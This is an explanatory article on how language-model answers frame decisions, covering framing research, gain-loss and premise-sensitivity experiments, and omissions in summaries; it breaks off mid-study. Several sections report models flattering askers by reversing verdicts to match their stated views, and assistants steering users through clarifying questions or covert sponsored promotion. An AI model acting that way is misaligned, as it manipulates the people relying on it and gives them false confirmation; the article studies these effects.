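# How language models frame questions for decision-makers

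## Framing, and how a model's answer enters a decision

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. People with decisions to make use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to condense long documents, get a briefing on an unfamiliar subject or ask what they should do. Every reply is a selection of information worded in a particular way, so it can influence a decision even when every sentence in it is true. Researchers call this framing, which means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out more than others. They had studied it in news reports and survey questions for decades before chatbots existed.

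Suppose a regional health official has a meeting in an hour and must take a position on a sixty-page proposal to close two small maternity units and move all births to one large hospital. She pastes the proposal into a chatbot, types "What are the benefits of this merger?" and reads only the half-page answer. It lists steadier staffing, lower running costs and specialists on site at night, all of which the proposal claims. The answer leaves out the proposal's chapter on winter travel times because she asked about benefits, and she goes into the meeting in favour of the merger.

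The official is invented, but ministers do use chatbots in roughly this way. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot. He gives it loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, and repeats this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Germany and Switzerland, describes the case in its review *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven of technology secretary Peter Kyle's prompts, including one asking why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI. The British government rejected later requests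 for longer lists as "vexatious". Outsiders therefore know very little about what ministers ask chatbots.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

The most famous demonstration of framing is a question about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes given as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although its outcome is the same as A's.

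All four programmes save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by how people value gains and losses, which people measure from a reference point set by the wording. Each additional life saved adds slightly less satisfaction than the one before, and each additional death adds slightly less distress. Square roots can roughly illustrate this pattern. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, about 14, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, about 8, so the certain option is more attractive. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths cause distress of √400, or 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths causes two-thirds of √600, about 16, so the gamble is more attractive. The respondents were students filling in a classroom questionnaire about an imaginary disease, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same switch among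 university faculty and physicians.

This is equivalence framing, which means describing the same facts in different words. The health official would have met it if the answer had told her that 95 percent of mothers could reach the new hospital within forty minutes, rather than that 5 percent could not. The answer she actually received used emphasis framing, which means selecting some true considerations and leaving out others. The political scientist James Druckman explains the difference in a research review, *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001). He recounts that people tend to support more government spending on the poor when they read that it helps poor people get ahead, and tend to oppose it when they read that it raises taxes. Both statements can be true, but they give different reasons.

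A preference that flips between two descriptions of the same fact rests on something arbitrary, and Druckman counts that as a failure of competence. With emphasis framing, someone who changes her mind after hearing about taxes may just be taking a relevant consideration into account. Druckman concludes overall that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, so the bigger problem with emphasis framing is that people may not hear the other considerations.

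In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In half a page, the maternity answer presents thin staffing as the problem, too many sites as the cause and the merger as the remedy. Entman holds that omissions may guide an audience as much as inclusions do, because people cannot weigh alternatives they know little about. He also warns against inferring a text's effect from its words alone, because salience depends on what the reader already knows and believes. An official who had once worked as a midwife in the hills would have noticed at once that the answer did not mention snow.

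### From question to choice

A model's answer reaches a decision through a series of steps, and something can go wrong at each.

Framing begins with the question. An official who asks a model "What are the benefits of this merger?" makes the merger the topic and requests only one side of it. The model then selects which considerations to include. When it reduces a sixty-page proposal to half a page, the official can't see what it left out, which might include the one risk that would have changed her mind. The model can also change how certain the remaining considerations sound. If "larger units may have fewer complications" in the proposal becomes "larger units have fewer complications" in the answer, the official ends up with a firmer belief than the evidence supports.

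A reader doesn't necessarily adopt the framing in a model's answer. Druckman distinguishes frames in communication, the words and emphases a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of the situation. A sceptical reader may discount the answer or ask a follow-up, while a hurried one may find it so clear that she mistakes understanding half a page about the proposal for understanding the proposal itself.

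She then weighs an option set, the courses of action she treats as available and worth considering. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage included only two remedies: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Reporters gave facts and evaluations on both, so the debate looked open, but negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly considered. Similarly, a model's answer can compare "merge" with "do not merge" fairly without mentioning a shared rota of midwives across all three sites.

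People can also miss options when two decisions are presented separately. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices, one between a sure gain and a gamble and the other between a sure loss and a gamble. Seventy-three percent picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the opposite pair, which gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750 and is therefore $10 better whether the gamble is won or lost. When another 86 people were shown the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. Similarly, separate briefings on staffing and ambulances could each be sensible and still lead a decision-maker to miss a better combination.

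The last step is the choice itself, and older research gives reason for caution about large claims here. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects where people met competing frames. A frame may therefore change someone's opinion without changing their vote. But the reassuring result for competing frames may not apply to an official who reads only one answer. Real use is also less orderly than this sequence. In Wildberger's four or five rounds, each answer feeds into the next question, which could widen or narrow the view.

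### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on fragments of text, which are whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a procedure adjusted billions of numbers inside the model to better predict enormous amounts of writing. The user's question and any document she pastes in are part of the text that the model continues, so their wording affects everything that follows. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Framing Matters* that reframing a scenario without changing its facts flipped the choices of small open models in 28.6 percent of cases on average. In a search engine, software first fetches web pages and selects passages from them to give to the model.

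After this first training, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training, often using human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Much of a chatbot's tidy layout, even tone and eagerness to help comes from this stage. Less welcome habits may come from it too, if raters happen to favour answers that sound sure or agree with the person asking. For mathematics and programming, developers can also check results automatically and reward the correct ones. They can check much less in a briefing. A rater can see that the half-page on the merger is clear and accurate, but she would have to read the sixty pages to know that it left out the winter roads.

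### Error, persuasion and sycophancy

Factual error is the failing people most often associate with chatbots. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union reported in October 2025 that popular AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. Voitl and Roth (2026) cite this figure in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, and add their own concern that framing in AI search summaries is largely invisible to the user. A fact-checker can catch an invented statistic by comparing it with the source, but could check every line of the maternity answer and find no error. Official guidance on AI in government commonly warns about false or discriminatory answers, and AlgorithmWatch objects that this misses answers that are accurate but skewed. Changes in certainty fall between factual error and framing, since turning "may reduce" into "reduces" keeps the topic and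 direction of the claim but makes it stronger than the source supports.

Deliberate persuasion requires someone who wants a particular outcome, but framing does not. A lobbyist can instruct a model to argue for a merger, and the result will be full of framing, but a model with no such instruction must still choose which words and facts to use. It is also hard to say when influence becomes manipulation. Druckman lists several definitions, such as leading people to preferences they would not hold if they had the best available information, and observes that each depends on knowing what people would have preferred in circumstances nobody can observe.

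Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view or premise of the person asking. The framing it produces varies with the asker, whereas a model might omit travel times for everyone. AlgorithmWatch tested for sycophancy with a prompt from a supposed policy analyst who needed replies to two emails about AI regulation. One email came from the office of a centre-left German politician and favoured strong rules. The other came from the office of a centre-right politician and raised concerns about the burden on firms. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The first reply said the evidence better supported strong regulation, the second said it better supported caution against sweeping regulation, and both gave their confidence as medium. The reversal did not occur in every case that AlgorithmWatch tried. The emails differed in both the sender's party and the opinion stated,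 so the example cannot show which the model responded to. Neither office would have had any sign that the other got the opposite verdict.

### How researchers measure an effect

When the outcome is a choice, researchers compare the share of people who make it under each condition. They can report the gap in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two can sound very different. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed Google searches from March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits without an AI summary and in 8 percent of visits with one. The rate with a summary was 7 percentage points lower, or 47 percent lower in relative terms. The two groups contained different searches, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap. Relative changes look most dramatic when the starting level is low.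 A rise from 1 reader in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 doubles the share but adds only 0.1 percentage points.

When people answer on a scale, the usual measure of a framing effect is the standardised difference, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (the usual measure of their spread). Suppose readers of one summary rate a merger at 54 out of 100 on average, readers of another rate it at 50, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the first group rate the merger above the second group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, put the average effect of positive against negative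 wording on moral judgements at d = 0.50, which corresponds to about 69 percent on the same assumption.

### How many people read such answers

The best recent figures come from a survey of 5,119 American adults that Pew ran from 17 to 23 February 2026 and published in June. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 60 percent said they read AI summaries in search results, 30 percent said they did not and 10 percent were not sure. The chart in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) shows that Pew asked whether people "ever" read them, so the 60 percent includes people who have done so once or twice. Among adults under 30, the share was 72 percent.

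Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025) reported that 58 percent of American adults referred to AI summaries when searching, while one in ten said they consulted nothing else. Pew Research Center's newsletter *Google announces changes to Search* cites the centre's August 2025 survey, in which 65 percent of respondents had at least sometimes come across such summaries, and only 6 percent of those trusted the information a lot. These are self-reports, and a person who says she distrusts summaries may still use one in a meeting.

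Somewhat fewer people use chatbots, where they ask for advice and longer briefings. Pew found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent used them daily. About 42 percent of adults searched for information with them, 20 percent sought medical advice, and 38 percent of employed adults used them for tasks at work. People use chatbots more for some kinds of decisions than for others. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8 percent of adults asked chatbots about that year's elections.

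## How the wording of a question shapes the answer, and how models narrow it

Anyone who asks a chatbot about a decision has to describe it, and the description may lean towards one answer. Researchers test for this by giving models the same choice in two wordings and counting how often the answer changes. The chatbot can also narrow the user's question, for example by replying "Is cost or speed more important to you?" There are many more experiments on how users' wording affects models than on how models' questions affect users.

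### Gains and losses

Early studies disagreed about whether models treat gains and losses as people do. Kenneth Payne subtitled a 2025 analysis "Prospect theory emerges in large language models". Prospect theory is the formal account behind Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the disease problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) lists Payne's work among several conflicting accounts, and its results suggest that the answer depends on the kind of model.

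The researchers put three pairs of gambles to 20 models and to 360 people in the United States. One pair offers an 80 percent chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500. In the loss version, the same amounts are losses. The gamble averages 4,000, so someone who compares only averages takes it when the amounts are gains and takes the certain 3,500 when they are losses. Prospect theory predicts the opposite choice in both cases. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the explanation they requested, and whether they gave the model the odds or a list of past outcomes. They asked each model 324 questions, ten times each.

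The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, behaved much like the person who multiplies. Gain or loss wording made little difference to this group, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to the wording and to which option came first. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for the split. The conversational models reacted to the wording more than the human participants did, but the measure makes people look less sensitive than they are. People split almost evenly when choosing among losses, so the change in wording could not shift their choices completely from one option to the other.

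However, winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so a person who prefers certainty in both cases is not being misled by the wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios closer to the disease problem, with 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares at risk. A safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and a gamble keeps all or nothing. Each scenario has a gain wording and a loss wording. Six models, all answering without a reasoning step, made 11,519 choices in November 2026. In some runs, a model could first open two, three or four of seven cards giving details such as cost, timing and the worst case.

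The table shows the gap Chandramouli and Gernand found, which is the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
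| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Most models had a smaller gap when given more information, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points with cards. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble and could have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also differed when there were no cards. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from a single scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". That sentence closely resembles the published disease problem, which may have been in the models' training data, but the explicit mention of death could also explain the result. Paraphrasing the scenarios changed the no-card gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a test that uses only one wording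 can be badly misleading about a model.

Officials and managers usually want advice rather than a choice between two gambles. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone considers a step with an uncertain result. One version of each scenario gives the chance of success, such as 60 percent, and another gives the chance of not succeeding, 40 percent. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

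The answer changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of cases. Only 0.6 percent were straight reversals between yes and no. The most common change, with 1,301 of the 2,153, was from "uncertain" when a model read the chance of success to "no" when it read the chance of failure. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which version they were reading. They found the advice riskier in tone and more directive when the question gave the chance of failure.

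Reasoning models also changed their recommendations here, GPT-5 in 33.4 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the steady models in the gambling study, in 32.6 percent. GPT-4o-mini changed most often, at 63.3 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B changed in about 22 percent. The results probably differ from the gambling study because a model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, whereas no formula settles whether a 40 percent chance of recovery justifies an operation. Reasoning models are now largely insensitive to gain and loss wording when arithmetic settles the question, but the evidence does not show the same for advice. When Zhang and colleagues converted the probabilities into one standard form before asking, changes in a smaller test fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, which suggests that the phrasing of the number is the main cause.

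### Values, time and vividness

Gain and loss wording is only one way to tilt a question. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment, rewrote each in a positive or negative light, and compared how people and eleven models then judged the sentiment. All the models shifted broadly as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52, and positive rewriting moved both people and models more than negative rewriting did. Judging sentiment is quite different from making a decision, but the result suggests that a model reading a sponsor's upbeat description of a project will register it as good news, much as a person would. That helps in predicting how the public will take an announcement, but not in checking whether the project is sound.

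Hwang and colleagues found that reframing dilemmas from medicine, law, ethics and personal life often flipped the choices of small open models. They emphasised the values behind the option the model had originally rejected, described one option by its immediate effects and the other by its distant ones, or made an option more vivid. Emphasising values had the largest effect, flipping 36 to 47 percent of choices depending on the model. Ordinary paraphrases with no intended slant flipped 18 to 22 percent, so perhaps half of that effect is instability. Vivid wording had no more effect than paraphrasing. Reframing can also be hard to distinguish from changing the facts. One of their examples turns a post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably consider a different post.

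The same researchers then tried to make the choices steadier without retraining the models. Their method, VALIGN, adjusts the numbers that a model computes internally while it reads a prompt. They first ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the pattern of numbers this question produces. They then compare the patterns for plain and reframed versions of many scenarios to find the four directions in which vividness and time wording shift them most. For each new decision, the software adds an instruction to set presentation aside and rely on core values, nudges the numbers towards the recorded value pattern, and removes their components along the four directions.

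VALIGN reduced flips from 28.6 to 13.2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.3 to 21.1 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 21.9 to 18.2 percent in Mistral 7B. Simply instructing the models to be objective raised the flip rate to between 51 and 53 percent, about what random answers would produce when there are only two options. A low flip rate does not prove good judgement, since a model could give the same poor answer every time. VALIGN also needs access to a model's internal numbers, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

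### Premises and agreement

A question can contain a claim as well as a slant. "Why did the pilot scheme fail?" assumes that it failed. In the text that models learn from, a list of reasons usually follows such a question. A model that challenges the premise has to contradict the user, which post-training may have taught it not to do.

Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested how a planted assumption affects accuracy. They gave ten models, five of them reasoning models, 400 questions in the style of the American radiology board examination, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Without any planted cue, the models answered 84.8 percent of the text questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.7 percent with a confident, expert-sounding but misleading statement, to 74.7 percent with a hint that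 the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and to 80.4 percent with a prominent but misleading fact.

On questions that included an image, accuracy fell from 59.5 percent to between 14.6 and 19.9 percent. Each question had four possible answers, so blind guessing would have scored 25 percent. Scores below that suggest that the cue led the models to a wrong answer instead of just confusing them. The reasoning models did better overall, and the others' accuracy fell disproportionately on the image questions. Dietrich suspects that training rewards answers that go along with confident phrasing, but the experiment did not test this. He also notes that a radiologist can give such a cue by accident when she mentions what she thinks the scan shows. The drop was measurable because board questions have known answers, but planning questions rarely do, so nobody would notice a similar drop there.

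Sycophancy is a further problem because the user may count the model's agreement as a second opinion. The value of an opinion depends on how often the adviser would have disagreed if the facts had been different. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a plan is sound. If a colleague who endorses 80 percent of sound plans and 30 percent of unsound ones approves it, the chance rises to 73 percent (0.80 divided by 1.10). Now suppose she instead tells a chatbot that she likes the plan, and that after such a remark it endorses 95 percent of sound plans and 90 percent of unsound ones. Its approval raises the chance only to 51 percent. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows why agreement that depends on the asker is nearly worthless as evidence, however well the reply argues for it. The two politicians' offices in AlgorithmWatch's email test would each have received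 this sort of false confirmation.

Users do want some responsiveness, though. An MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about an American election found that models "can be sensitive to steering" and described a trade-off between following a user's direction and staying neutral (reported in Fortune, 2025). Sarah Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that a chatbot could begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. That would make the opening question less influential but give more influence to whatever the chatbot asks next.

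### How a clarifying question can settle a choice

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) worked out mathematically how much influence that could be. They are economists at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the work while at Google Research. Their paper is purely theoretical, with no experiments or tests of real chatbots.

In their model, a user wants one item from a list, such as a restaurant, but knows nothing about the individual items. The assistant has its own ranking of them, which might reflect safety, fairness or advertising income, but does not know hers. Each question, such as "Casual or fine dining?", divides the remaining items into groups. The user can sense how good each group is on average and picks the better one. The assistant then asks another question about the items in that group, and this continues until she picks a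 group containing a single item.

Suppose a user is choosing among four restaurants she doesn't know. If she knew them, she would value A at 10, B at 6, and C and D at 0. The assistant is steering her toward B, so it asks, "Would you like B, or something else?" She values B at 6 and the other three at about 3.3 on average, so she takes B and never learns about A. If the assistant had asked, "A, or something else?", she would have taken A, so the outcome depended on the question even though she chose sensibly each time.

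This power is limited because she always moves to a group at least as good as the current average, so she can never end up with an item worth less to her than the average of the whole list, which is 4 here. No series of questions will get her to C or D. But she gets no warning that a better item was available. In the model, a user never regrets an earlier answer when she judges it by the group averages she saw at the time.

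The problem is harder when the assistant has to guess what the user likes. Suppose it ranks four items from most to least profitable, and she values them at 0, 1, 0 and 3. Offering the second item first would work, because it is worth 1, the rest average 1, and in the model she accepts ties. But if the assistant first offers the most profitable item, she rejects it, and the second item must then compete with a remainder averaging 1.5. She rejects that too and ends up with the least profitable item. Any fixed order of offers can fail in a similar way. Banchio and colleagues prove that the best policy is to offer single items in a random order with carefully chosen probabilities. With n items, this guarantees the assistant at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned if it had known her tastes, or a third with four items, but it guarantees nothing for the user.

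In the result most relevant to briefings, the assistant does best by showing the user only the item it prefers if she does not know that other options exist and has nowhere else to go. Hiding items no longer benefits the assistant if she can judge the value of what is missing and get it elsewhere. An official who knows her field is in this second position, while one who asks about an unfamiliar subject is closer to the first.

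In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for demands for full transparency. His theorem gives little support for an argument against disclosure, because its guarantee holds even if everybody knows the probabilities. A company could publish them and keep only the random draws secret. The model also assumes that people can judge the average quality of a group without effort, which is far easier with restaurants than with hospital mergers.

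### What users do when a model steers

Conversation with a chatbot can change people's choices, at least when someone designs it to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those using a conventional search engine, 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book, barely above the 20 percent expected by chance. Of those using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored titles, 61.2 percent did, and the vast majority did not notice the steering. The experiment is weaker evidence about typical use, because choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision and an ordinary chatbot is not instructed to promote particular options.

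People also resist a model's suggestions. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), a chatbot for thinking through decisions proposed which aspect to consider next, and users took its default direction at 105 of 232 points (45 percent). When they declined, the suggestion often still prompted them to explore a neglected aspect that they chose themselves. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users' conversations over time, found that ChatGPT increasingly steered with follow-up suggestions and that more participants were following them.

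A chatbot can also narrow a conversation by adding nothing new. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants on simulated customers who did not yet know what they wanted. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked customers to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. Some models restated the features under discussion instead of introducing new ones, and none explained a technical feature unprompted. No model uncovered more than 54 percent of a customer's preferences. Questions like these leave non-experts with only the considerations they started with, though they may feel thoroughly consulted.

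### One question, two briefings

In this invented example, a county must decide what to do about a coast road that floods every winter and is the only route to three villages. Engineers estimate in a note that a proposed sea wall has a 70 percent chance of lasting thirty years. Two officials attach the note and ask the same chatbot for advice.

The first decision-maker writes, "The wall has a 70 percent chance of lasting thirty years. How should we protect the road?" The chatbot restates this as a choice of flood defence and asks whether cost or durability matters more. She answers durability. Her briefing compares the wall with a raised roadbed, calls the case for the wall promising but uncertain, and recommends a survey.

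The second writes: "The wall has a 30 percent chance of failing within thirty years. How should we keep the villages connected?" The chatbot restates this as a problem of access and asks which journeys matter most. She names ambulance and school bus trips. Her briefing advises against relying on the wall. It proposes upgrading an inland farm track and stationing an ambulance in the largest village from November to March.

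The different verdicts on the wall match the most common change Zhang and colleagues observed, from "uncertain" when the question gives the chance of success to "no" when it gives the chance of failure. The officials got different options because they typed different goals, and the clarifying questions then kept them to those options. Once the first official had answered a question about durability, the conversation was about structures, and nothing in it would have led her to the ambulance.

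## Which risks a model names and which it leaves out

The county official who asked how to protect the coast road got a briefing that did not mention ambulances. She can notice a missing risk like this only if she reads more widely or already knows the subject well enough to expect it. People often ask for a briefing because they lack both the time to read widely and that background knowledge.

In the 1970s, psychologists measured how badly people cope with such gaps, using reasons why a car won't start. Their results explain why an omission by a language model could matter. The evidence on how often models leave out an important risk is newer and much patchier.

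### The car that would not start

Engineers study possible failures with fault trees, diagrams that branch from an unwanted event into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. The unwanted event was a car failing to start and delaying a trip by at least a minute. One group of students saw a tree with six branches and a seventh category for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees with only three of the six branches and a category for everything else. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

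The same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, later published the average estimates, which the table shows in whole numbers.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 people) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | – |
| Starting system | 20 | – | 36 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | – |
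| Ignition system | 14 | – | 34 |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | – |
| Mischief | 5 | – | 7 |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 47 | 61 |

People with the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and another 8 to other problems. People whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there on average. They attributed most of the missing failures to the battery and the fuel system, which made both seem far more troublesome.

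People made the error even though the instructions had told everyone that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A chatbot's closing remark that its list is not exhaustive may not prevent it either. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged cars less likely overall to fail to start. So an incomplete list of risks can make a project look safer overall and make the listed risks look too important.

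Knowing the subject helped only somewhat. The researchers repeated the task with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw a pruned tree put 22 of every 100 failures under "all other problems", but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the share of failures belonging to the removed branches into the catch-all category, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same pruned tree. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference is uncertain.

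Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the catch-all category. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). For someone reading a chatbot's answer, each explanation would call for a different precaution. Thinking up more risks before reading would help with availability, but it would not help a reader who assumes that the model would have mentioned anything serious.

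People who distrust a model may still be influenced by it. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants mostly said they preferred user reviews to AI summaries, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such.

### A formula for what a list does

Tversky and Koehler explained results of this kind in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

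P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description (replacing a general category with its parts) raises its support. People can picture "a landslip, a fallen power line or a burst water main" more easily than "other causes".

Suppose the official is wondering what will close the coast road next. In her mind, flooding has a support of 6 and "other causes" has a support of 2, so she puts the probability of flooding at 6/8, or 75 percent. A colleague then breaks "other causes" into the landslip, the power line and the water main, which together have a support of 3. Her estimate for flooding falls to 6/9, or 67 percent, although she has learned nothing new about the road. In probability theory, a category is as likely as all its parts together, so the list should not have changed her estimate.

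The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the students forgot. Students who saw the full tree attributed 53 of every 100 failures to the battery, fuel system and engine, and 47 to everything else. If the three visible branches kept a support of 53 in the pruned tree, the 14 percent estimate for other problems implies a support of only about 9 for that category. Lumping the remaining causes together would therefore have removed about four-fifths of their support.

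The theory also predicts that someone who judges several risks one at a time will give probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, because each time she compares one clearly described risk with a vague "anything else". Tversky and Koehler found this pattern to be stronger for judgments of probability than for judgments of frequency. The students in the car task estimated a frequency, as a number out of 100, so an official who judges how likely something is could be further off than they were.

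A list of risks can exaggerate some risks as well as leave others out. In *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when they saw it split in two, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. A chatbot that lists ransomware, phishing and data theft separately but gives flooding one line may therefore make computer crime seem a greater threat than flooding. Describing flooding in more detail would probably not correct this.

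### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

Researchers have mostly used summaries to study what models select, because they can compare a summary with its source or with one that a person wrote. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC News articles. Each summary is a single sentence, so it has to leave out almost all of the article.

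One article reported on mislabelled meat in South Africa. In the human summary, a study found that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. The machine-written sentence describes a "growing scandal" over meat that has hit the country. Both are compatible with the facts, but the machine-written version omits the study and frames the story as one of public outrage.

Pastorino and Moosavi counted a summary as framed if it presented the article through a recognisable interpretation, whether by selective emphasis, omission, loaded wording or assigning blame. Three GPT models acted as a jury and labelled each summary by majority vote. Human experts also labelled 320 of the summaries. They agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels, and judged 16.3 percent of the summaries the jury had labelled neutral to be framed. In the final rates, each summary the jury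 labelled framed therefore counts as 0.778, and each one it labelled neutral counts as 0.163. If the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries framed, the estimated rate is 60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163, or about 53 percent.

The rate for human summaries was lowest in health and science, at 31 percent, and highest in political news, at about 53 percent. Many of the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, exceeded the human rate in health and science, and nearly all of them did in politics. Smaller models often stayed below the human rates, but mainly because their writing was too garbled to convey much interpretation.

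These results are good evidence that a fluent summary can add a slant that a human summary of the same article lacks. They are weaker evidence about omitted risks, because the single "framed" label covers loaded words as well as omissions, so the rates don't show how often a model left something out. The experts checked only machine summaries, but the same correction is applied to the human ones, even though a jury of GPT models might make different mistakes on human prose. The results also come from 27 systems that are all now old.

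Models can consistently omit the details that give readers reason for caution. Benjamin Chin-Yee of Western University in Canada worked on tests of ten models, which could drop details that limit a finding's scope when they summarised scientific texts. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a summary of a headlamp review that left out complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port.

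### The collision that most summaries left out

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, posted in September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, counted what ChatGPT and Gemini left out of video summaries. They made two 25-second videos with the computer game Grand Theft Auto V. In each, a red car reaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. Each system summarised each video five times, for a total of 20 summaries.

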